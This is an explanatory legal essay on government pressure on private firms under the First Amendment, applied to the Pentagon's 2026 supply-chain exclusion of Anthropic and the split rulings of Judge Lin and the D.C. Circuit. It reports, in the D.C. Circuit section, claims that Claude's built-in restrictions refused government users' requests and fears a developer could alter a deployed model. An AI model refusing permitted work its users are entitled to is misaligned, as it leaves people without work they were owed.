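Rhode Island once had a state commission to protect young people from indecent books. When most of its members found a book objectionable, the commission sent the distributor a notice on official stationery. It reminded him that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions to the attorney general, and told him that the local police had its list of objectionable books. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about them. The distributor began withdrawing the listed books, and the publishers sued.

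In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for publishers whose books a Rhode Island commission had listed in notices to a distributor. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, since it could neither ban a book nor prosecute anyone. The majority held that the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats, so he had not stopped selling the books voluntarily. The state had conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene, so the commission had suppressed books that Rhode Island could not have banned. The Court still allowed officials to talk informally with a firm if they genuinely want to help it obey a valid law.

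Later courts applied the rule to firms that handle only a speaker's money. In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and MasterCard demanding that they "immediately cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to place ads on Backpage, a classified advertising website with an "adult" section. According to the entry *Backpage.com, LLC v Thomas J. Dart, Sheriff of Cook County* in Stanford's WILMap database, both companies complied and stopped processing payments for every ad on the site, including those unrelated to sex.

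That November the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for Backpage. Judge Richard Posner accepted that Dart could say what he liked about the site, but wrote that an official may not shut down an avenue of expression through the "actual or threatened imposition of government power or sanction" (quoted by Courthouse News). The court ordered Dart and his staff to stop threatening the card companies, but only as preliminary relief to protect Backpage while the lawsuit continued. The order did not prevent a prosecution, and federal authorities seized the site in 2018.

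Speakers tend to lose when the official has nothing to threaten the firm with. In 1991 the appeals court in Washington doubted that official criticism of shops selling *Penthouse* magazine violates anyone's rights when the government threatens no sanction. In 2023 the appeals court in San Francisco sided with Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had complained to Amazon about its promotion of a book on Covid-19 but, acting alone, could do little to punish the company.

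### A regulator and the insurers

The National Rifle Association's case tested the rule on insurers, which neither carried the group's message nor took payments for it. In 2017, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, began investigating Carry Guard, an NRA-branded insurance policy that covered gun owners even for intentional crimes, which New York law did not allow. In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's that month and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

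In April Vullo sent banks and insurers letters encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA and consider their "reputational risks". US bank supervisors have since begun to give up that vague standard. Lloyd's, Lockton and Chubb later admitted insurance violations and paid a total of $13.3 million. They also agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, including lawful ones.

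The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, examined the letters, the meeting and the settlements separately and found each one acceptable. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and told courts to consider such conduct as a whole. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that a reasonable person could take, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. The Court approved four factors that lower courts had used as a guide:

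- the official's word choice and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor decides a case. Vullo's tone in the letters was mild, but she could investigate any insurer in the state, refer it for prosecution and negotiate fines. Lloyd's agreed to her terms at the meeting, and its board minutes recorded that the gun issue had become a regulatory matter. The justices saw no difference between threatening to prosecute a firm if it refuses and offering to overlook its violations if it agrees.

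Vullo argued that the insurance was illegal anyway and that selling insurance is not speech. The Court rejected both defences because a regulator may pursue violations but may not use them as leverage to suppress a customer's opinions.

The justices did not decide what Vullo actually said to Lloyd's, because they had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that coercing a third party does not by itself violate the First Amendment. For business ties like those between the NRA and Lloyd's, she thought courts should ask whether the official had retaliated against the speaker, and whether the official would have done the same without the speech.

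In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit ultimately granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had put the illegality of their conduct beyond debate. The earlier cases involved pressure on the speaker or on someone who distributed the speech, such as a bookseller's distributor or a billboard company. Vullo had pressed the NRA's business associates over insurance, which carried no message. The court added that its own judges had wrongly ruled for her in 2022, so it could hardly expect her to have known the law in 2018. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2026.

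An official who copied Vullo today would struggle to argue that the law was unclear. But the Supreme Court held in 2022 that the Constitution alone does not let people sue federal officials personally for damages over retaliation for speech. A company facing federal pressure therefore usually has to seek a court order to stop it.

### Murthy v. Missouri

A court order against government pressure is hard to get if the pressure has already worked. During the Covid-19 pandemic, federal officials repeatedly urged social media companies to remove posts the officials considered false. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued, and a Louisiana judge restricted contact between many officials and the companies. An appeals court kept much of that order. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone.

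The plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The platforms had their own rules and reasons for removing posts, and some had begun limiting the plaintiffs' posts before the officials contacted the platforms. Each plaintiff needed evidence linking restrictions on their own posts to a particular official's pressure. They also had to show that this was likely to happen again, because a court order governs only future conduct. By then much of the pressure had eased.

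The case then returned to Louisiana, where the judge let the plaintiffs seek more evidence of standing. After taking office in January 2025, President Trump declared in an executive order that the previous administration had violated Americans' speech rights. The two sides settled in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them remove the plaintiffs' posts. The Surgeon General and the agencies may still give the platforms information and say that a post is wrong.

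The order lasts ten years from the judge's approval and protects only the plaintiffs. If an agency breaks it, the judge can only make the agency retract its statement. Louisiana Attorney General Liz Murrill's office welcomed the power to enforce it, but the settlement is weak evidence of how a court would have ruled. The government admitted nothing, and two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take jobs in the health agencies they were suing. The order would not have prevented the Justice Department's demand that Apple remove ICEBlock, because it doesn't cover the department or app stores.

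### When the government is the customer

A government has more freedom when deciding how to spend its own money. The main precedent concerns Marvin Pickering, an Illinois teacher whose school board dismissed him for criticising its finances in a letter to a newspaper. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled for him. It weighed his interest as a citizen in discussing public matters against the board's interest as an employer in running its schools efficiently. The letter had not interfered with his teaching or the running of the schools.

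In 1996 the Court extended this balancing test to contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment can protect a contractor from losing work for speaking out, but that the government can still prevail by showing that its interests outweigh the speech. The justices left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. The appeals court in San Francisco has since applied the test to a refusal to award contracts, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its Anthropic ruling.

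Under the balancing test, a contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can then show that its interests outweigh the contractor's, or that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

Officials can also seek silence or agreement in advance by making it a term of a government benefit or contract. Such a term is called an unconstitutional condition when it requires the recipient to give up a constitutional right. The leading modern case is Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The groups worried that this would alienate governments and make it harder to work with sex workers.

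The Supreme Court struck the condition down for the American groups. Congress could decide what its money paid for, and it could stop grantees from using the money to promote prostitution. It could not use the grant to control what a group professed as its own belief, which the group would carry into everything else it did. (In 2020 the Court held that the groups' foreign affiliates had no such protection, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.)

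Under these cases, a government may refuse to buy but may not punish speech. No developer has a right to a sale, so a government can turn down a model whose licence does not suit it. But governments buy so much that officials who could withhold contracts from critics would control opinions they have no power to ban. The Northern District of California court reasoned that the balancing test covers decisions about the government's own contracts. When officials interfere with dealings between private companies, they use a power that no ordinary customer has, and the test no longer gives them extra latitude.

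### Three invented instructions

Suppose a developer called Northlight has campaigned publicly against the use of AI in policing, and its usage policy forbids that use. The table applies the four factors to three instructions about Northlight's model.

| Factor | Request to a cloud provider | Contract term on permitted uses | Threat to drop contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "We would be grateful if you reconsidered hosting Northlight" | "The model must be available for all lawful police work" | "Any contractor that uses Northlight will lose its contracts" |
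| Power over the recipient | Export licences for the provider's chips | The choice of supplier for one contract | The contractors' government sales |
| Reaction | The provider removes the model within two days | Northlight declines to bid | Contractors drop the model, even for private customers |
| Stated consequences | None | Loss of this sale | Loss of all government work |
| Likely result | Depends on context | Lawful | Unlawful if officials want to punish Northlight's campaign |

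Polite requests are the hardest to judge. An official who only passes on a security flaw and leaves the decision to the provider is using persuasion, but the result changes if the official mentions the provider's pending export licence in the same call. In a 2003 case that the Second Circuit discussed in its 2025 ruling, a New York borough president had asked a billboard company to remove a church's sign. He told the company to contact his lawyer and mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" it earned from its billboards in the borough. The court found an implied threat.

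The contract term should survive, because it describes the product the police want to buy. Northlight loses one sale and keeps its policy for everyone else. The result would probably be different if the police required Northlight to drop the restriction for all its customers, or to declare support for police use of AI. Either demand would reach beyond the contract, and the second closely resembles the pledge in the HIV/AIDS case.

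The threat to contractors has the clearest wording and the widest reach. Losing business can be as coercive as prosecution. In 1991 the Second Circuit ruled against a village official who had hinted at a boycott of local businesses because their newsletter ran an advertisement criticising the village government. But the government's reason for a threat still matters. If a laboratory had found that Northlight's model leaked police files, a ban on contractors using it might survive a free-speech claim, at least for police work. The leak would not easily explain a ban that also covered the contractors' private use, and a court could treat the extra restriction as a sign that the leak was a pretext.

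### Threats that nobody wrote down

Careful officials make threats in person, but courts can infer a threat from the surrounding facts, and the NRA's complaint shows which facts help. The NRA alleged that Lockton's chairman had telephoned it in distress and said the company would cut ties to avoid "losing [its] license" to do business in New York. It also alleged that other organisations, including two bar associations, offered similar policies, which let it compare how the regulator treated different clients.

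Coercion is hard to prove because the best witness, the company the official pressured, still depends on that official. An insurer that testifies against its regulator must still answer to it, and a defence contractor has the same problem. A plaintiff can demand internal documents only after persuading a judge that its claim is plausible, which may be impossible without the documents. The NRA passed that stage because someone at Lockton talked and Lloyd's kept minutes. A company whose partners end the relationship with a form letter may never get that far.

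### Showing that the pressure made the difference

Defendants can argue that the intermediary would have acted without government pressure, as in *Murthy*, or that the government would have acted the same way whatever the plaintiff had said.

The insurers' case illustrates the first defence. After the Parkland shooting, companies across the country faced public anger about their links to the NRA, and some cut ties. A plaintiff can answer by comparing insurers. If those licensed in New York left and similar ones elsewhere stayed, the regulator is a better explanation than public opinion. Timing matters too, since a firm that leaves the day after meeting the regulator probably left because of the meeting. This evidence may not satisfy a judge who wants proof about one particular firm.

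The second defence requires the government to show that it would have taken the same action, not just that it could have. This defence succeeded in 2026, when the appeals court in San Francisco ruled for the Trump administration in a case brought by federal employees' unions, although an official document accompanying the executive order contained hostile remarks about the unions. The order itself rested on national security grounds, and the court found that the president would have issued it anyway. Officials therefore have a better chance in court if they keep their anger out of formal documents, even if anger was the real reason for the action.

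### Whether a usage policy is speech

The First Amendment does not automatically protect an AI developer's usage policy, even though the policy consists of words and often reflects its makers' values. A lease also consists of words, but a landlord who bans pets is setting terms for a flat. In 2006 the Supreme Court rejected a similar First Amendment claim from law schools that kept military recruiters away from their usual hiring events in protest at the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Observers could not tell what the schools meant without an explanation, and the Court said that conduct does not become speech just because someone explains it. By that reasoning, refusing to license a model for surveillance is mostly a business decision.

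A developer's public argument for the policy is a much easier case. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT filed in Anthropic's appeal, treats the company's advocacy of limits on AI surveillance as a matter of great public concern. The California judge held that Anthropic was speaking when it told the Pentagon and the public what it would not allow and why, rejecting the government's argument that the dispute involved a contract and no speech. She did not have to decide whether the usage policy was itself speech.

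If the government punishes a developer that has publicly explained its limits on how its AI is used, the developer has a strong free-speech claim. A developer that quietly refuses the same terms and suffers the same punishment may have to argue that its refusal was expressive, or rely on other laws. Developers who want constitutional protection therefore have a reason to make contract disputes public, even though doing so annoys the officials on the other side.

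Limits trained into the model may be closer to speech, because they affect what it writes. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to display under their own rules. A developer could argue that it makes a similar choice when it trains a model to refuse certain requests. Even so, an agency buying a model for its own staff can probably specify how that copy answers. An order to change the version sold to the public would be much harder to defend.

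### Too weak or too strong

First Amendment scholars filed briefs on both sides of *Vullo*. Critics who think the law is too weak point out that officials seldom need to spell out a threat. In a brief published by the Alaska Department of Law (2024), a group of states complained that federal courts had come to require explicit threats, a complaint the Supreme Court's ruling largely answered. Shapiro (2025), of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would go further and ask whether the government's actions as a whole chill speech, even without an explicit threat. In *Against Jawboning* (2015), the law professor Derek Bambauer argued that officials act illegitimately when they use informal threats to get results they lack the authority to order.

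The remedies are a more serious weakness than the test. The libertarian Cato Institute's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* criticises the decision to grant Vullo immunity after the justices had ruled for the NRA. Under that decision and *Murthy*, the target may have no remedy if an official makes one private threat and the intermediary obeys. A court may refuse an order because no further threat is likely, and refuse damages because no earlier case was similar enough.

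Others worry about the effect on honest officials. Vullo argued that a ruling for the NRA would stifle government speech and hamper law enforcement, and Hawaii and nine other states supported her. At the *Murthy* hearing, Justice Jackson said she was concerned that the plaintiffs' approach would hamstring the government in emergencies. An official who learns that a hosted model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent should call the host at once, without first asking a lawyer whether the call might look like a threat. Howe (2024) reported in *Supreme Court rules for NRA in First Amendment dispute* that even some who welcomed the *Vullo* decision insisted that the government must remain free to persuade.

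The present test protects that call, because the official wants to prevent a poisoning and has no interest in the developer's opinions. The test gives less guidance when an official has both safety and political motives. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* notes that the justices spoke approvingly of the Second Circuit's four factors but reversed its result. If two courts can reach opposite answers using the same factors, a cloud company's lawyer cannot be sure how a third would rule.

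Requiring officials to put in writing any request that a company drop a supplier would help both sides more than a stricter legal test for coercion. Honest officials could prove what they had said, and the supplier would have evidence to show a judge. The FDIC has had a similar rule for account closures since 2015.

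## How two courts judged the exclusion of Anthropic

Hegseth signed two exclusions of Anthropic on the same day, for reasons drawn largely from the same memo. Anthropic won in one court and lost in another. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. In Washington, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel found that the Pentagon had dropped a supplier for refusing an essential contract term.

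### Why there were two cases

Congress sends challenges under the two supply-chain statutes to different courts. A supplier can contest a section 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 has no such rule, so those challenges start in a federal trial court. Anthropic's California case also covered the president's order to agencies and Hegseth's post on X. Judge Lin therefore ruled on three measures, while the D.C. panel ruled on one. Neither court could cancel the exclusion the other was reviewing.

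| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Both | Anthropic files its two cases |
| 26 March | California | Judge Lin blocks the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case continues |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The panel refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | California | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims and grants a permanent injunction |
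| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The panel upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

Judge Lin's March order was a preliminary injunction, which protects a party while its case is pending if it seems likely to win. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes her observation that the president's ban would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from designing its website with Claude. Her order restored the situation as it stood before 27 February, but it left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. The two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

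In April the D.C. panel considered whether to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military AI purchases during a war. The panel did not decide whether the exclusion was legal, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called its caution right. The panel also avoided ruling on the Justice Department's argument that Congress had never given the court power to suspend an exclusion under this statute.

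Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider, and Anthropic then filed a second, "protective" petition against that refusal, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). The court merged the two petitions later that month.

### Judge Lin on retaliation

Both sides agreed that Judge Lin could decide the California case on the written evidence, as Roger Parloff noted in Lawfare's live account of the hearing. She granted summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when nobody genuinely disputes the important facts.

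A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Government lawyers argued that a contract dispute involved no speech. Judge Lin relied on a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's pay bargaining as speech on a matter of great public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others, so the argument depended on motive.

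Both posts had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Judge Lin read this as a complaint about public pressure rather than hard bargaining, because the private talks had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon replace it. She also found evidence in Emil Michael's formal memo, where a reason he gave for distrusting Anthropic was that it had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon.

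The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without trouble, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused its terms. Judge Lin answered that the usage limits had also existed for two years without trouble, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She added that the government had undercut its own argument by saying it would have feared tampering whatever the contract said.

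The government also wanted the court to apply the more forgiving balancing test used when an agency ends a contractor's work. Judge Lin held that the test did not apply because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went far beyond managing contracts. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the test covers only decisions to keep or end contractual relationships, and that the judge had to view the measures as a whole.

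She applied the test anyway and reached the same result. The government had offered no evidence that national security required such broad measures, which extended to agencies with no security role. At the hearing, its lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

### Notice, definition and missing steps

On due process, Judge Lin followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in Hesai's case. Anthropic had lost its reputation and its right to compete for federal work, so the government had to give it a warning and a chance to reply unless there was an emergency.

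A warning would have been useful, because the main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic could have corrected that mistaken belief in a letter. The remaining concern was about future models, and the Pentagon decides when to install those. Judge Lin accepted that the government can often use section 3252 without warning, for instance against a foreign adversary. But Anthropic was an American company with substantial federal business, and the government had little basis for claiming secrecy after filing its entire record on the public docket.

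Judge Lin then held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. She concluded that Congress had aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The government argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, and that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions. She did not defer, because the record did not explain how months of open bargaining would lead to secret sabotage. She reasoned that if being difficult made a vendor an adversary, the secretary could bypass the ordinary protections for contractors whenever he distrusted one.

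The Pentagon had also skipped steps that section 3252 and its own regulations require:

- Hegseth declared that no milder measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
- He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of milder measures.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations give that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said a reorganisation in 2025 had moved the work to his office, but he did not say that anyone had changed the regulations.

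The government called these errors harmless. Judge Lin could excuse them only if they had clearly made no difference, and she would not assume that a better-informed secretary or a properly briefed Congress would have acted the same way.

Judge Lin also concluded that the Pentagon's reasons looked like a pretext, because Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced the result and later changed his account of the danger. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision that lets an official begin with a preferred outcome, but officials in that case spent six weeks reconsidering, while Michael took one business day.

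### The conceded point and the claim Anthropic lost

Judge Lin held that Hegseth's post banning private dealings with Anthropic was a final agency action. Anthropic then won its challenge to the ban because government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers by ordering every agency to stop using Claude. The company had cited four purchasing statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Judge Lin found Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority of his own.

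The loss did Anthropic little harm, because the judge still stopped agencies from carrying out the order, on free-speech and due process grounds. It matters more to other suppliers, because it would be harder to challenge a president who quietly told agencies to drop a company and showed no sign of a grudge.

The government asked Judge Lin to leave the section 3252 designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its errors, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. She refused because Hesai had shown only that the procedure was faulty, while Anthropic had shown that the designation itself was unlawful.

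### The D.C. Circuit majority

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. President Trump appointed both. George H. W. Bush appointed Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, and Joe Biden appointed Judge Lin. The May hearing had shown which way the panel was leaning. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

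Katsas began by describing how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which includes values such as privacy and political freedom, and to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic presents this training as a safety measure, but the majority saw it as evidence that a private company decides what each new version will and won't do.

The dispute over the definition was about two verbs in section 4713, "manipulate" and "deny". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it, and that a refusal denies the user a function. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

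This reading also led the majority to reject Anthropic's best technical argument, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic will train. In the California case, the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's own testing would miss a flaw in a new version.

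The majority deferred heavily to the Pentagon's judgment about risk. Katsas, writing for the court, found "ample support" for that judgment. He wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also relied on the dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

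Both examples have weaknesses. Judge Lin's ruling describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation. But the majority did not need proof that Claude would fail in battle, because the statute concerns what a supplier "may" do.

Katsas also accepted that milder measures were not reasonably available. He reasoned that the alternative was a slow and expensive inquiry into every use of Claude by every prime contractor, and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" instead.

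Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had claimed urgency without good reason, to avoid giving the company the usual 30 days to reply. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic could not show that an earlier chance to reply would have helped. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had rejected the reply in June. Anthropic's due process claim failed because the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to give notice and hear objections after acting.

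The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing the any-lawful-use term rather than for favouring more AI regulation.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the dispute over intent

Judge Henderson called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing and said she saw no evidence of malice, Axios reported. In her dissent she concluded that Anthropic did not meet section 4713's definition either. The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Based on the terms before it, she read the word as covering deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

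She also reasoned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Section 4713 differs from section 3252 in ways that favour the majority, since it is not limited to adversaries and uses a milder verb than "subvert". Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and another item, extracting data, includes no reference to motive.

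But everyone who makes software shapes its design. If that counts as manipulation whenever the product then refuses to do something, the majority's definition covers nearly every AI developer. It would seem to cover OpenAI, which has said publicly that it keeps technical controls over the models it provides to the Pentagon. The definition would also make "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" nearly redundant, although courts usually try to give effect to every word in a statute.

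Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argues that Congress's statements while writing the law point to a different kind of threat, but accepts that this history can't settle the question by itself.

A broad definition would matter less if courts strictly enforced the statute's other conditions, which require that exclusion be necessary and that milder measures be unavailable. The majority deferred to the Pentagon on those conditions too, so a supplier that openly limits its product has few arguments left against exclusion.

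### How far the rulings conflict

The D.C. majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. That is fair on the definition, but other parts of the two rulings are harder to reconcile.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Do the rulings conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, under section 3252 | No, under section 4713 | No, because the statutes use different words |
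| Milder measures | The Pentagon never considered any | The Pentagon could choose a clean break | Partly, since both statutes set the same test |
| Timing of notice | Before the exclusion | Afterwards was enough | Yes, on whether there was an emergency |
| Reason for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term | Yes, though Judge Lin also had the posts to consider |

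Judge Lin had more evidence of anger, including a boycott with no legal basis, and could treat the formal designation as part of the same punishment. The D.C. panel reviewed only the formal exclusion. This explains some of the difference between the rulings. But Michael's memo was central to both cases, and it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority. He made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term and did not ask it to stop criticising the Pentagon, so Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by signing, even if it kept criticising. The timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the public explanation led to the designation, because Anthropic gave both in the same statement.

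Both the refusal and the criticism probably mattered. If Anthropic had refused in private, the Pentagon would very likely still have stopped using Claude, and it might still have excluded the company as a subcontractor. It seems much less likely that Hegseth would have forbidden contractors to have any private dealings with the company.

Section 4713's notice rules provide for urgent cases, but a statute cannot lower the minimum notice the Constitution requires. In Hesai's case, five weeks before the September ruling, the same court had required the Pentagon to show specifically why early notice would do harm. Dependence on Claude during a war might meet that requirement. But Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency that could not wait 30 days.

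### Criticism and defence

Judge Lin's critics say she treated an operational problem as a free-speech case. Joel Thayer, who supported the government in the D.C. case, agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he thought she gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier its missions depend on. This criticism has some force against her ruling on the formal designation, because a commander has reason to worry about a licence dispute even if the supplier is honest.

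That argument is much weaker against the rest of the ruling. The government did not defend the ban on private dealings, and it offered no evidence that the Treasury or the housing regulator needed to drop Claude for security reasons. Judge Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Defenders of the D.C. ruling stress the military's freedom to choose its vendors. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, read the ruling as confirming that the military can turn away a vendor whose limits might interfere with vital missions. Anthropic never disputed this. It objected to the means, since the Pentagon can stop buying from a company without declaring it a security risk or ordering contractors to remove its product from their work. The Pentagon answers that ending its own contract would not have kept Claude out of other companies'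 systems, and on this point the majority has the stronger argument if the statute covers Anthropic at all.

Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The secretary must still make written findings and notify Congress, and a court can still review the result. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warned that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Although the decision found no punishment for speech, a contractor can't know in advance whether a court will see its public statements as the cause of an exclusion or as background to it.

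### What the law allows now

Judge Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and stopped agencies from carrying out the president's order, but the section 4713 designation remains in force.

| Use of Claude | Current position |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon buys it | Not allowed under the section 4713 exclusion |
| A contractor uses it to perform a Pentagon contract | Not allowed where the exclusion applies |
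| The same contractor uses it for private customers | Allowed; Hegseth's ban has no effect |
| A civilian agency buys it | Allowed; the agency may choose another product, but not to carry out the president's order |
| A company with no government work uses it | Allowed, as it always was |

For military work, the surviving designation has nearly the same effect as the cancelled one, and it covers more products. Anthropic's victory in California therefore protects its civilian and commercial sales but does not return it to the Pentagon's supply chain. Heads of civilian agencies can also use section 4713, and under the majority's reading they could exclude Anthropic after making their own findings. Judge Lin's injunction might not stop them if they had a real security reason, and only the D.C. Circuit could review their decision.

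The Pentagon's March memo set a 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products, which on its original terms ended at the start of September. After the March injunction, however, the government told contractors to reinstate the products. The D.C. ruling leaves the exclusion in place, so a contractor that still relies on the reinstatement message for Pentagon work should ask its contracting officer for a written answer about whether it still applies.

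In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic asked the same three judges to reconsider or the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, arguing that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the circuit's own decisions and Judge Lin's judgment. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they do not show how often the court has denied such petitions.

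Even if the full court reheard the case and threw out the panel's judgment, the Pentagon could still enforce the designation unless the judges also suspended it. The panel refused to suspend it in April.

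## Oversight of purchasing decisions and its gaps

Few purchasing decisions reach a judge. Public comment, procurement statutes, protests by losing bidders, congressional committees and auditors are supposed to check the rest. Each of these applies only when triggered by a specific event, such as a new regulation or a lost bid, and officials can often get what they want without triggering it.

### Making rules without rulemaking

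A US agency that wants to issue a rule binding the public must normally publish a proposal, collect comments and answer the important ones. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, exempts matters relating to contracts from this procedure. The exemption is sensible for a term that affects one seller and one purchase, but harder to defend for a clause that GSA can add to all its Schedule contracts at once.

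Congress closed part of the gap with a separate statute, now 41 U.S.C. 1707. It applies to any purchasing policy, regulation, procedure or form that has a significant effect outside the agency or imposes significant costs on contractors. The agency must publish the text in the Federal Register, take comments for at least 30 days, and normally wait 60 days before the policy takes effect. Officials can skip the wait in urgent cases, but the policy is temporary until they have considered comments.

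GSA first proposed its AI clause through a Schedule update with two weeks for comments, which fell well short of this. It never put that draft into force, so no court had to decide whether the procedure was lawful. GSA published the June redraft in the Federal Register and allowed 47 days for comment.

That fixed the most obvious defect, but the final text also contained terms that nobody had been able to comment on, including the right to stop using a model at any time. Because GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, it can keep this nominally temporary departure in place for years without ever finishing a formal rule.

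The comments still helped, since GSA dropped its broad licence and capped vendors' removal costs after reading them. There is no comment process for terms that an agency negotiates with one company. If the Pentagon turns Hegseth's any-lawful-use instruction into a standard clause, it should have to publish the clause, but outsiders may never see the same wording if contracting officers add it to agreements one at a time.

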